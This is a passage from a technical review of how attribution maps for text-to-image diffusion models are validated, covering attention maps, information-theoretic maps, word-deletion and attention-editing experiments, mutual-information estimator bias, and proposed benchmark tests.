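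Better tests exist for related problems. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for explanations of segmentation networks. It alters the highlighted pixels and checks whether the prediction changes. They found a trade-off between faithfulness and stability that doesn't show up when people judge the maps by eye. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses synthetic images, in which the correct attribution of every pixel is known, instead of human outlines, but acknowledges that these images lack the variety of natural scenes.

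The most direct test for image generators would produce several maps for each word, across many prompts and starting noises, and score each map on its overlap with the object's outline and on how well it predicts which pixels change when the word is changed. If the maps with higher overlap also predicted the changes better, overlap would be a reasonable substitute for the prediction test, which takes more computation. The test should also measure how well the outline and CLIPSeg's map predict the changes. If they did as well as DAAM or CMI, the DAAM and CMI maps would provide no information about the generator beyond where the object is.

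One could separate the two sides even more sharply by training a small generator on synthetic scenes in which "striped" before "ball" always means that the wall behind the ball is striped and the ball is plain. Changing the word would confirm that the generator had learned this rule. A correct map for "striped" would highlight the wall and not overlap the ball at all, but a human rater would find an incorrect map that highlighted the ball sensible.

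## Do the maps predict what happens when the prompt changes?

A direct test of a word's influence is to change the word and see whether the picture changes where the map is bright. Kong and colleagues ran this test on photographs. CMI maps predicted the changes better than attention maps did, but neither predicted them well.

### Deleting a word from a photograph's caption

A deterministic sampler follows a fixed path from noise to picture, so it can also run backwards, from a photograph to the noise that would have produced it. Kong and colleagues ran a 100-step sampler backwards from captioned photographs, using the original captions, and then forwards again. With the same caption, they almost always recovered the photograph with high fidelity. They then repeated the forward run with one word omitted or swapped for a similar one, such as "zebra" for "horse" or "airplane" for "kite". Typically,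 much of the original detail survived and only the parts related to the word changed, but some edits had no visible effect.

They measured the size of a change by its L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two pictures. They then calculated Pearson correlations, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. The image-level correlation compares a word's total score with the total change, across many pictures. The pixel-level correlation compares the heat map with the map of changes inside each picture, and is then averaged over the pictures.

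| Correlation with the change | CMI | Attention (DAAM) |
|---|---|---|
| Image level | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Pixel level | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The squared correlation is the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for. For the variation between pictures, this is about 12% with CMI and about 6% with attention. CMI is therefore the better predictor if the difference holds up, but it still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

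The pixel-level correlations varied widely around their averages. In one published example, the correlation with the changes was 0.73 for CMI and 0.77 for attention. In another, it was 0.25 for CMI and −0.21 for attention, so the attention map tended to be brighter where the picture changed less. Both kinds of map usually matched the changes well when they stayed local, and poorly when a small edit altered the whole picture. Kong and colleagues attribute these failures to the fact that images are generated step by step.

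Their clearest case in favour of CMI is the image of a woman in a hospital bed, where omitting "bed" from the caption left the bed in place. They attribute this to redundancy with the rest of the caption. But the starting noise came from a photograph that already contained the bed, and it may have preserved enough of the layout to bring the bed back. Generating pictures of "a woman in a hospital" from fresh noise and counting how many show a bed would help separate the two explanations. Swapping "bed" for "table" would also be useful, since replacing a word can change the picture even when omitting it doesn't.

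Kong and colleagues claim that omitting a word with low CMI should have little effect, while omitting one with high CMI may have a local or a global effect. This claim is one-sided, so a correlation is a poor test of it. Suppose omitting any of three words with a CMI of 0 changes nothing, and omitting three words with a CMI of 1 changes the picture by 0, 1 and 5. The claim about low CMI is right every time, but the correlation is only 0.55. A count of how often omitting the words with the lowest CMI left the picture almost unchanged would be more informative. Kong and colleagues say it generally did, but they don't give a count.

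### How much weight the correlations can bear

According to the paper, the correlations come from 100 image-caption pairs, ten for each of ten object categories. With so few pairs, CMI's lead could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.15 to 0.50 for the correlation of 0.34 and about 0.05 to 0.42 for the correlation of 0.24.

However, the published margins of error are only 0.010 and 0.011, which would be normal for a sample of roughly 7,000 pairs. The full dataset has 6,927 pairs, so the paper may name the wrong dataset. The pixel-level margin of 0.002 also suggests this. With 100 pictures, a margin that small would mean the correlations for individual pictures typically varied by about 0.02, but the two published examples differ by 0.48 for CMI. If the calculation used the full set, CMI's lead is probably not due to chance.

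Every word in the test names a labelled object, so the test doesn't check CMI's strongest prediction. Most verbs, adjectives and adverbs had a CMI close to zero, which means that deleting them should change almost nothing. If deleting "red" from a full caption turned a red car blue, that prediction would be badly wrong.

CMI also has a built-in advantage. In the simplest deterministic sampler, each step turns the noisy picture $x$ into $ax + b\hat\epsilon$, where $a$ and $b$ depend only on the noise levels. The runs with and without the word start from the same $x$, so after one step they differ by

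$$b\,\big[\hat\epsilon(x\,|\,y_*,c)-\hat\epsilon(x\,|\,c)\big].$$

CMI squares this same difference between guesses and sums it over noise levels. We should therefore expect some agreement between CMI and the edit, which makes a correlation of 0.34 seem low.

The link is loose for two reasons. First, squaring discards the direction of each push. A word's pushes of +1 and −1 at the same position cancel, while two pushes of +1 add up to 2, yet the squares are the same in both cases. Second, the two runs contain different pictures after the first step, so their guesses differ because of the picture as well as the word, whereas CMI uses only noisy copies of the original photograph.

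Because of this overlap, the test can't show whether the information theory adds anything, though that doesn't matter to someone who only wants a forecast. A natural competitor is the plain difference between the two guesses at the first step, which needs only two runs of the denoiser, compared with 200 for CMI at 100 noise levels. Regenerating the picture without the word also takes about 200 runs with a second-order solver, which runs the denoiser about twice per step, so one could instead see the actual change for about the same amount of computation as CMI.

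L2 distance can also be larger when an object moves slightly than when one disappears. If a striped blanket has pixel values of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, shifting it by one pixel changes all six values and gives a distance of about 2.4. Removing one white stripe gives a distance of only 1. Similarly, a pale bed could disappear against a pale wall and count as a smaller change than a slight shift of the blanket.

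Guidance could change the results too. Kong and colleagues describe the edit using only the prompted denoiser and don't mention guidance. With guidance, the unprompted estimate cancels when we subtract one run's first estimate from the other's, which leaves $(1+w)$ times the difference between the prompted estimates. Stable Diffusion's guidance scale equals $1+w$ and defaults to 7.5, so the first difference between the runs would be 7.5 times as large as without guidance. A word that had no visible effect in the test might have one at that setting.

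*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) gives some evidence for this concern. Weaker guidance gave better reconstructions of photographs but limited how much they could be edited. With generated pictures, changing one word of the prompt often gave a completely different picture, even with the same starting noise and a deterministic sampler. The mostly local edits in the photograph test may therefore result from its starting noise and weak guidance.

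### Removing "cow" and "mouse"

Dewan, Zawar and colleagues use DiffusionPID to find words that a prompt doesn't need. If two words have high redundancy on an object and one has little unique information, deleting that one should barely change the picture. To test this, they add noise to a generated picture and denoise it with the shortened prompt, instead of inverting the picture deterministically.

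In one example, the model had drawn a giraffe with a cow's face, and the redundancy map was bright on the face. Deleting "cow" from the prompt changed little. In another, deleting "mouse" left a similar picture, while deleting "laptop" changed it drastically. The MI, CMI and DAAM maps for "mouse" were all bright, which the paper counts as a failure of those methods. CMI appears to predict the wrong result here, although how bright a map looks depends partly on its colour scale.

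The test supposedly covered 2,255 prompts in five sets, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports how many deletions behaved as predicted or how much the pictures changed. The supplement only adds pictures for three more prompts, such as "a clock and a vase", and doesn't state how much noise the edits used. With very little noise, no deletion could change a picture much, although the result for "laptop" is a partial control for this.

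The prediction may not require the image model. DiffusionPID never gives positive unique information to the word that BERT rates as more probable, so it will tend to mark that word as removable. "Cow" is presumably more probable than "giraffe", and "mouse" more probable than "laptop", so the rule "delete the more common word" would make the same two predictions. A better test would include many pairs in which the picture depends on the more common word.

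### What editing the attention weights shows

Attention has better evidence than these correlations, because researchers can change the weights themselves and see what happens. Hertz and colleagues ran Imagen twice from the same noise, once with the original prompt and once with an edited one. In the second run, they replaced the attention weights with those from the first, but kept the new prompt's value vectors:

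$$\text{output}_i = \sum_k A^{\text{old}}_{ik}\,v^{\text{new}}_k.$$

Reusing the attention weights from "lemon cake" to generate "pumpkin cake" kept the cake's shape and turned the lemons behind it into pumpkins. Without the old weights, the edited prompt gave a completely different composition. In another example, reusing only the weights for "butterfly" preserved the butterfly while its surroundings changed.

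They also varied the size of the intervention. Using the old weights for more of the denoising steps made the new picture more like the original. When they used them for every step of an edit from "bicycle" to "car", the model drew a bicycle again. In another experiment, they multiplied one word's weights by a number between −2 and 2, which made a fluffy ball more or less fluffy and changed the amount of snow on a mountain. These results are example pictures, so they don't show how reliably this works, but it would be hard to explain why the effect grows and shrinks with the weights if the weights didn't matter.

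*Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation* (2023) finds the same link as *Prompt-to-Prompt*. It reports that when the attention maps drift during an edit, the structure of the picture drifts too. It therefore steers the edited run towards the original maps.

These experiments show that cross-attention affects the picture. A word's effect depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight, so the experiments don't establish the stronger claim in *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) that the size of a weight reflects the extent of the word's effect.

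Adding up the heads creates another problem. Hertz and colleagues kept the maps for the heads separate in their edits, and averaged them only to display them. Suppose that at one position, the value of "bed" is +1 in one head and −1 in another, and that the layer simply adds the results:

| Weight in head 1 | Weight in head 2 | Summed map | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.6 |
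| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

A summed map has the same brightness in all three cases, so it can't distinguish a strong push from no push, or one direction from the other. The edits use the separate weights, which contain this information. Their success therefore supports attention as a mechanism but doesn't validate DAAM's sum.

The sum also treats all denoising steps alike, while Hertz and colleagues found that the early steps settle the composition. A map from a late step might outline the bed neatly when the bed's position can no longer change. Apart from the butterfly and the single-word scaling, most of their edits carried over the weights of several words together. These edits show that the weights jointly fix the layout, but not that each word's map is accurate on its own.

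Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) dispute part of this account in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*. They trained small classifiers to recognise which of ten colours or ten animals a prompt named, using only the attention map for that word. The reported accuracy, averaged over the layers, was 76% to 93% for colours and 93% to 98% for animals, compared with 10% for guessing. So a word's map contains information about which word it belongs to, as well as a location.

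That can spoil an edit. When they carried over the old cross-attention maps in every layer, a dog failed to turn fully into a rabbit, and a black car didn't turn coral. They got better results by copying only the self-attention maps, which relate image positions to one another, from layers 4 to 14. This preserved the layout while letting the object change.

A classifier can show that a map contains information, but not that the network uses it, so the failed edits are the more important result. They suggest that DAAM is incomplete. A word can affect one position through cross-attention, and that position can then affect others through self-attention, which DAAM leaves out. This may be one reason its maps predict so poorly where changes occur. The failed edits don't refute *Prompt-to-Prompt*, which already warned that carrying over the weights for too many steps restricts the edit.

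### Removing words before or after the text encoder

The text encoder mixes information between words, so deleting "bed" from a prompt can also change the vectors for "woman" and "hospital". The attention map for "bed" doesn't cover those vectors, so deleting the word may be an unfair test of the map.

*Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by encoding the full prompt first and then replacing selected vectors with those of meaningless padding tokens. The experiments used 1,053 prompts with five starting noises each and covered four models, including two versions of Flux. A vision-language model answered yes-or-no questions about what the pictures showed.

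Many tokens were unnecessary. The encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", but only the vector for "lic" produced a pelican on its own. In names and words with several tokens, 52% of the tokens couldn't produce the object alone. Removing such tokens left 98% of the previously correct pictures correct, and the overall failure rate fell from 16.5% to 13%. "Correct" means the picture still matched the prompt, so it could have changed in other ways.

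These tokens would make a good test for attention maps, since DAAM gives every token a region. If the map for "pe" is as bright over the pelican as the map for "lic", then brightness doesn't predict what happens when you remove a token.

Kaplan and colleagues also checked whether one word's vector contained another word's object. It did in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs, about 11%. In "a pool by a table", for instance, the vector for "pool" produced a pool table. For the other 89%, it should matter less whether a word is removed before or after encoding. The 11% is rough, because the vision-language model's answers matched human judgments in only 81% of the checked cases of this kind, compared with 93% for whether a token produced its own object.

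Other recent work changes the prompt to find out which words matter, without making a map of the picture. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) varies the instructions given to image editors such as Instruct-Pix2Pix and assigns each word a weight. Its examples include edits with and without the word "snowing". *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) reports that some kinds of edit, such as removing the main subject, reduce the match between the picture and the original prompt, while rephrasing an existing detail usually has little effect.

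### Shapley values for words

Deleting one word at a time gives a misleading answer when either of two words, such as "bed" and "mattress", is enough to produce a bed, because each word then gets a score of 0.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by adding the words in every possible order and averaging what each word contributes. Let $v$ be 1 if the picture contains a bed and 0 if it doesn't. Whichever word comes first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each word gets a Shapley value of ½. For two words the formula is

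$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(1)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(1,2)-v(2)\big].$$

If $v$ is the average information that the words provide about the picture, the first bracket is the MI of word 1 and the second is its CMI. The Shapley value of word 1 is then halfway between the two. "Sofa" and "couch" would therefore get some credit even when both have a CMI near zero.

The drawback is that this requires many prompts. Ten words have 1,024 possible subsets, each of which must be run with several starting noises, and many aren't sentences. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) addresses a related computational problem, but it assigns credit to contributors of training data, such as artists named in the captions, instead of to the words of one prompt.

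### What a decisive experiment would look like

The main difficulty is to distinguish a wrong map from a correct map of an effect that later spreads through the whole picture. One way to do this is to remove the word gradually. At every step, the sampler could use a mixture of the two guesses:

$$\hat\epsilon_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\hat\epsilon(x\,|\,y_*,c)+\lambda\,\hat\epsilon(x\,|\,c).$$

The word is fully present at λ = 0 and absent at λ = 1. At λ = 0.05, the layout would usually stay in place, so the changes should show where the word acts directly. If a map predicts these small changes but not the changes at λ = 1, it describes the direct effect correctly, and the repeated denoising causes the mismatch. If it doesn't predict the changes at λ = 0.05 either, the map is wrong about the direct effect.

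This mixture favours CMI, because both use the same two guesses. The experiment should therefore also reduce the word's attention weights gradually, as in *Prompt-to-Prompt*, and replace the word's vector after encoding. A map that predicts the results of all three interventions would be much more convincing than one that predicts only the results of the intervention most similar to how the map is calculated.

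Every prompt also needs a control edit, such as deleting "the" or replacing a word with a close synonym. If deleting "the" changes the picture as much as deleting "bed" does, we can learn little about beds from the change. The competing predictions should include DAAM, CMI, the map of another word from the same prompt, and the difference between guesses at the first step.

L2 distance shouldn't be the only outcome measured. *LOCUS* (2026) is a useful example to follow, although it studies a generator that draws a picture token by token instead of by diffusion. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "a red car" and "a blue car", and copies internal activations from one run into the other. It then counts how often the car's colour switches while the rest of the picture stays similar enough. A diffusion version could report these switches for colour words, and whether the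 object is present for nouns.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) suggests another measure for testing how words are ranked within a prompt. In its tests of vision-language models, it ranks input tokens by their scores, removes them in up to 20 groups, and tracks the effect on the model's response. Removing a prompt's words in the same way, highest-ranked first, should change the picture early if the ranking is right. This would test whether the scores of different words are comparable, which is unclear in DAAM because it gives every word its own region.

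With 200 prompts, 50 starting noises and four edited versions of each picture, the experiment would need 50,000 pictures. DiffusionPID needed roughly seven seconds per picture, including its maps. At that rate, Stable Diffusion 2.1 could probably produce them all in about four days on one graphics card. Computing CMI for every picture would take longer, but a random sample would be enough for a first comparison.

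## Can the information estimates be trusted?

Information maps are measured in nats or bits, so their values can be right or wrong in a way that attention scores can't. The theory guarantees these values only for the best possible denoiser, and Stable Diffusion's trained network falls short of that by an unknown amount.

The shortfall hardly matters for a map of where "bed" changes this network's predictions, because the network's mistakes also affect the images it generates. The claim that "bed" carries 3 nats of information about a picture is stronger and requires a network that is close to ideal.

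### Two errors with opposite signs

Even the best denoiser makes some squared error, since the noise hides part of the picture. A trained denoiser makes a larger one. Write $e$ for the extra error without the prompt and $e_y$ for the extra error with it. The standard estimate subtracts the prompted error from the unprompted one, so on average it equals

$$I(x;y) + \tfrac12\int (e - e_y)\,d\alpha.$$

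The true information in the Gaussian example was 0.69 nats. With some invented extra errors, the estimate changes as follows:

| Extra area without the prompt | Extra area with the prompt | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.49 |

Equal errors cancel, but unequal errors can make the estimate too high or too low. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. In the appendix to *DiffusionPID*, Zawar and colleagues give the same warning about their estimates of redundancy, uniqueness and synergy. Both groups still expect reasonable estimates, because neural networks are good at this kind of prediction.

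Even good guesses may not be accurate enough, because small errors add up over a whole picture. Stable Diffusion's latent has 64 by 64 positions with four values each, or 16,384 values. Suppose the prompted guess has an extra squared error of 0.001 per value and the unprompted guess has none. Over the range of 12 units of α that Kong and colleagues used, the estimate for the picture is wrong by ½ × 16,384 × 0.001 × 12, or about 98 nats. At a single position the error is 0.024 nats, or 0.035 bits. For comparison, the brightest colour in their maps of edited photographs represents 0.15 bits per pixel.

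The orthogonal estimate, which most of the maps use, has a different kind of error. Franzese, Bounoua and Michiardi (2023), in *MINDE*, analyse an estimator that also squares the distance between two predictions. Let Δ be the difference between the two ideal guesses, and δ the difference between the errors in the two trained guesses. The estimate then adds up

$$\|\Delta+\delta\|^2 = \|\Delta\|^2 + 2\,\Delta\cdot\delta + \|\delta\|^2.$$

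An error that both guesses share, however large, cancels out of δ. Stable Diffusion uses the same network for both guesses, so they probably share some of their error. But if Δ is 1 at some position, a δ of 0.3 raises the square from 1 to 1.69, and a δ of −0.3 lowers it to 0.49.

For a word irrelevant to the picture, Δ is zero and only $\|\delta\|^2$ remains, which can't be negative. An irrelevant word therefore gets a positive score whenever it changes the network's prediction, so a low CMI is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score of a nonsense word in the same place in the caption.

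The orthogonal estimate tends to be too low when the true information is high, as *MMG* found in tests with 10 to 15 nats. *MMG* attributes this to trained networks smoothing out their predictions, which brings the two guesses closer together than the ideal ones would be. The standard form was more accurate in those tests, while the orthogonal form did better at low information, where random variation is the larger problem. A single word at a single position provides very little information, so $i^o$ may suit a map but not the total for a long caption.

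Some older estimators do give a lower bound. *MMG* points out that the number of samples they need may grow exponentially with the true information, and that their estimates often can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size. For a batch of 256 examples, that limit is 5.5 nats. It is reasonable to give up the bound in order to measure larger amounts of information.

### From the formula to a real image model

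Even with a perfect denoiser, the integral would have to be limited to a finite range of noise levels. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, Kong and colleagues integrated from α = −5 to α = 7. In the Gaussian example, this range misses only 0.6% of the information. If the measurement were 1,000 times more precise, the range would miss 17%, because very fine detail makes a difference only when the picture is nearly clean. Words rarely specify detail that fine, so this is probably a minor problem for prompts. Limiting the range can only lower $i^o$, because the omitted contributions can't be negative.

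Random sampling causes an error that more computation can reduce. In the Gaussian example, drawing 50 noise levels from the logistic distribution gives a standard error of about 6% of the true value, and drawing 200 halves it. Kong and colleagues' segmentation scores suggest that the first 50 draws bring most of the benefit. CMI maps made with a single noise level had an mIoU of 21.7%, about 11 points lower than with 50, while going from 50 to 200 added only about a point. Zawar and colleagues show for one prompt, about a cat and an elephant, that more draws make the maps less grainy without moving the bright regions. But more draws don't remove the network's own errors, so a map can stop changing and still be wrong.

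Training may also leave a denoiser more accurate at some noise levels than at others. The information integral counts every unit of α equally, but training procedures differ in how much weight they give to each noise level. Kong and colleagues argue that this shouldn't matter much for a flexible enough network, because the best guess at one noise level doesn't depend on the guesses at the others. But a real network uses the same parameters for all noise levels, so improving its guesses at one could make them worse at another. *MMG* addresses this by training a first denoiser, finding the noise levels at which it starts to be effective, and concentrating the final training and the sampling on them. Anyone who measures information with a ready-made image generator has to accept the weighting of noise levels used in its original training.

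Estimates for single words are a more serious problem. MI compares the network's prediction for a one-word caption with its prediction for a blank prompt, and CMI compares its predictions for the full caption and for a caption with a gap. One-word captions and captions with gaps are presumably rare in training, whereas blank prompts and full captions are common. The errors in the two predictions are therefore less likely to cancel than when a full caption is compared with a blank prompt. A simple check would be to replace the prompt "bed" with "a photo of a bed" and see whether the map for "bed" changes.

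Guidance creates another mismatch, because Kong and colleagues measured information without it, but users normally generate pictures with it. Leaving it out is sensible for photographs, partly because guidance adds unwanted content to pictures. For a given noisy picture, guidance at the default scale multiplies every squared difference between the model's predictions under two prompts by about 56, so the map's pattern stays the same.

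Guidance changes the pictures themselves. In the Gaussian example, a measurement of 4/3 left possible values of $x$ with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A deterministic sampler with guidance at 7.5 would instead produce values very close to 1.44, with a standard deviation below 0.01. The standard estimate averages 0.82 nats over the true distribution of $x$ given this measurement, but it is 1.34 nats at 1.44. Information measured on guided pictures can therefore be too high even if both denoisers are perfect, because the pictures are exaggerated examples of their prompts. This affects *DiffusionPID* more than the work of Kong and colleagues, because Zawar and colleagues measure pictures that the model itself generated.

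The last step is to draw the map, which both groups enlarge from the latent, so an edge that looks smooth and precise may come from just two measured numbers. The encoder also uses pixels from outside each 8 by 8 block when it computes the corresponding latent position, so the score at that position may partly reflect the neighbouring blocks.

### Matching pictures to captions

No one knows the true information between a photograph and its caption, so Kong and colleagues tested whether their estimate is higher for the right caption than for a wrong one. They used the ARO benchmark, which tests a model's sensitivity to how words fit together by rearranging the words in captions. For a photograph of a boy sitting on a chair, a wrong caption might describe a chair sitting on a boy. Two of the four datasets, on attributes and relations, have one wrong caption per picture, and the other two, with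 captions from COCO and Flickr30k, have four.

The comparison includes OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with texts and has the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 2.1. It also includes an earlier method that chooses the caption with the lowest denoising error. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

| Method | Attributes | Relations | COCO word order | Flickr30k word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
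| Random guess | 50.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| OpenCLIP | 64.6 | 51.4 | 32.8 | 40.5 |
| Denoising error | 62.9 | 50.0 | 23.5 | 33.2 |
| Denoising error, with extra training on hard examples | 67.6 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 48.6 |
| Information ($i^o$) | 72.0 | 69.1 | 40.1 | 49.3 |

The information measure performs best on all four datasets, without any extra training. When Kong and colleagues repeated the test with three random seeds on 1,000 examples from each dataset, accuracy varied by only about a point, so sampling noise isn't a major concern. They conclude that earlier work underestimated how well diffusion models understand composition.

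The results for individual relations make this conclusion look less secure:

| Relation | Examples | Information | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| to the left of | 7,741 | 51.2 | 50.5 |
| to the right of | 7,741 | 49.3 | 49.8 |
| on | 1,684 | 75.6 | 51.0 |
| wearing | 949 | 84.1 | 44.9 |
| behind | 574 | 39.9 | 54.4 |
| sitting on | 175 | 78.9 | 49.7 |
| covered by | 36 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| covered in | 14 | 14.3 | 50.0 |
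| beneath | 10 | 50.0 | 90.0 |
| feeding | 10 | 50.0 | 100.0 |

The overall 69.1% appears to be a plain average over the 45 relations in the published results, so the 10 examples of "feeding" count as much as the 7,741 examples of "to the left of". If every example counts equally, the information score still leads OpenCLIP, but by much less, getting about 56% right compared with about 51%.

Another possible explanation for the score's successes is that a sensible caption moves the denoiser's prediction further than an absurd one, whatever the picture shows. The score does well when the scrambled caption is absurd, such as one in which a shirt wears a man. It performs at chance on left and right, where both captions are equally sensible and only the photograph shows which is correct. Kong and colleagues describe most of the gains as low-hanging fruit, from verbs that link a subject to a very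 different kind of object.

The results below 50% support this suspicion, because a score that contained no information about the right answer would be correct about half the time. The information score was correct in only 17 of 66 cases for "covered by", "covered in" and "covered with" combined, and in about 229 of 574 cases for "behind". Something other than the photograph seems to push the score towards the wrong wording.

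It is also odd that $i^o$ does so much better than the denoising error. The unprompted error is the same for every caption, so choosing the lowest prompted error is the same as choosing the highest $i^s$. With an ideal denoiser, $i^s$ measures how probable the caption makes the picture, which is what the task requires, but $i^o$ measures only how far the caption moves the denoiser's guess. $i^o$ may do better because it is less noisy, or because it is higher for sensible sentences. Scoring the same pairs of captions against unrelated photographs would distinguish the two explanations. If the correct caption still scored higher, $i^o$ would be measuring the text.

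### Choosing pictures that fit the prompt

In *Information Theoretic Text-to-Image Alignment*, Wang, Franzese and colleagues (2024) used pointwise information to judge how well a generated picture follows its prompt. Their formula squares the distance between the prompted and unprompted guesses, as $i^o$ does. For each of 700 prompts, they generated 50 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1, ranked them by information, and took the 1st, 25th and 50th. They then ranked these three again with two established measures, BLIP-VQA and HPS. BLIP-VQA uses a vision-language model's answers to questions about the picture, and HPS predicts human preferences, including preferences about looks.

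Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, and is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The ranking by information had a τ of 0.40 with BLIP-VQA's ranking and 0.68 with HPS's, which means that it ordered about 70% of the pairs of pictures the same way as BLIP-VQA and 84% the same way as HPS. Pictures from the top, middle and bottom of a ranking are easier to order than close neighbours, so agreement over all 50 would probably be lower.

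Wang and colleagues also showed 46 people each measure's top-ranked picture and let them select as many as they liked. People selected the BLIP-VQA picture in 73.5% of cases, the information picture in 69.1%, and the HPS picture in 52.2%. The result for information is good for a score that requires no second model. A random picture from the 50 would have been a useful fourth option, because it would have shown how often people select any picture the model makes.

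The most practical evidence comes from fine-tuning. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues kept only the picture with the highest information, and trained Stable Diffusion further on these pictures. They did this separately for six kinds of prompt. Some of the BLIP-VQA scores on new prompts:

| Kind of prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 49.7 | 65.0 |
| Shape | 42.7 | 50.1 |
| Texture | 50.0 | 65.8 |
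| Positions of objects | 15.8 | 18.5 |
| Average of all six kinds | 45.8 | 53.6 |

The average was also higher than the 51.2 reached by the best of the six competing methods. In a small study with five people, the share of pictures judged to fit the prompt rose from 36% to 48%.

For the positions of objects, the training pictures came from another model that specialises in such prompts. With pictures from Stable Diffusion itself, the score rose only from 15.8 to 15.9. Choosing among a model's own pictures can't help much if hardly any of them are right. Image quality also fell slightly, as the average FID rose from 17.1 to 18.7. Lee and colleagues also had mixed results when they trained on a related quantity. Their two-object pictures improved, but counting got worse.

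Measuring information accounts for only part of the gain. When Wang and colleagues chose the training pictures by HPS instead, the shape score still rose from 42.7 to 46.9, more than half of the improvement. The method also uses its estimates only to rank pictures for the same prompt. If every estimate were ten times too high, it would choose the same pictures, so these results can't show that the values in nats are correct.

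### Distributions with known answers

Checking the accuracy of the estimates requires data whose mutual information is already known. Franzese and colleagues used a benchmark of 40 such tasks. The tasks are based on distributions for which a formula gives the mutual information, such as correlated Gaussians, and many of them add a reversible transformation. These transformations make the data harder to model but, because they are reversible, don't change the mutual information.

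The best version of MINDE came within 0.1 nats of the true value on 35 of the 40 tasks. MINE, an older neural estimator that optimises a lower bound, did so on 24. *MMG* reached 37 with the orthogonal form, and 39 when the noise levels were also adapted to each task. These results are good evidence for the formula behind $i^o$ when researchers train the denoiser for the estimation task.

The remaining difficulties are easier to see in the individual results for the standard form, here with adapted noise levels:

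| Data | True information (nats) | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 1 + 1 values | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian, 25 + 25 values | 1.29 | 1.21 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian, 50 + 50 values | 1.62 | 1.79 | 0.31 |
| Heavy tails, 3 + 3 values | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Heavy tails, 5 + 5 values | 0.45 | 0.77 | 1.06 |

The estimates become less stable as the number of values grows, and when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are common, the spread of the estimates is larger than the true information. The orthogonal form reduces this problem considerably. But the largest benchmark task has 100 values and less than 2 nats of information, while a Stable Diffusion latent has 16,384 values. The benchmark networks were also trained on 100,000 examples from the distribution being tested, whereas Stable Diffusion was trained on ordinary captions and Kong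 and colleagues gave it "bed" on its own or a sentence with a gap. A high benchmark score therefore supports the method but doesn't show how accurate it is in this use.

Both groups also ran tests on MNIST digits, where the total information is unknown but must obey certain rules. The information between a digit and its top rows should grow as more rows are included. Adding rows already included should not change it. Two unrelated digits together should give twice the information of one. Franzese and colleagues report that all versions of MINDE did very well, and *MMG* also passed.

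### Checking the division among pixels

All of these tests check totals or their order, but an attribution map is meant to show how a total is divided among positions. Suppose the true scores for the word "bed" at a wall, a headboard, a mattress and a footboard are 0, 1, 3 and 1. An estimate of 3, 1, 0 and 1 has the correct total of 5, but it assigns most of the word's influence to the wall. Random errors also affect a map more than a total, because much of the noise at individual positions averages out when thousands of them are added together.

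How the total is divided among positions also depends on how the model stores the picture. Suppose a word changes the guess by 1 at one position and by 0 at its neighbour. The squares are 1 and 0, so the first position gets all the credit. If the encoder had stored the sum and the difference of the two values, each divided by √2, both changes would be 0.71 and both squares 0.5. The total is 1 either way. Franzese and colleagues prove that a lossless encoder leaves the total unchanged, but there is no comparable guarantee for each position's share.

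With little extra work, the MNIST tests could also check how the information is divided across the image. An experimenter could place two unrelated digits side by side and give the denoiser the top rows of the left one. The right digit is independent of those rows, so any score on the right would be an error. The tests so far used compressed versions of the digits, but this one would have to run on the pixels or on a latent that keeps the two halves separate.

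A test on coloured patches would go further, because the correct value is known for every pixel. Each picture would have four square patches of 16 pixels each, with a coin toss deciding whether each patch is red or blue, and a caption that gives the colour of one patch. The caption then contains $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, of information about the picture. By symmetry, an ideal map gives 0.043 nats to each pixel of that patch and zero to all the others. If the caption states that patch's colour twice, in two different words, the CMI of each word should be zero.

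A small denoiser trained on such pictures would show how large the errors are under good conditions. Researchers could then add the problems of a real image model one at a time, for example by leaving one-word captions out of the training data, generating the pictures with guidance, or doing the calculation in latent space. The amount of information that appears outside the correct patch would measure how much error each problem adds.

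To run a version of this test on Stable Diffusion itself, one could paste a small red or blue square into the corner of ordinary photographs, choosing the colour by coin toss, and fine-tune the model on captions that name the colour with one of two invented words. The rest of the photograph is unrelated to the coin toss, so apart from slight spillover in the encoder, the map for the invented word should be dark everywhere except in that corner.
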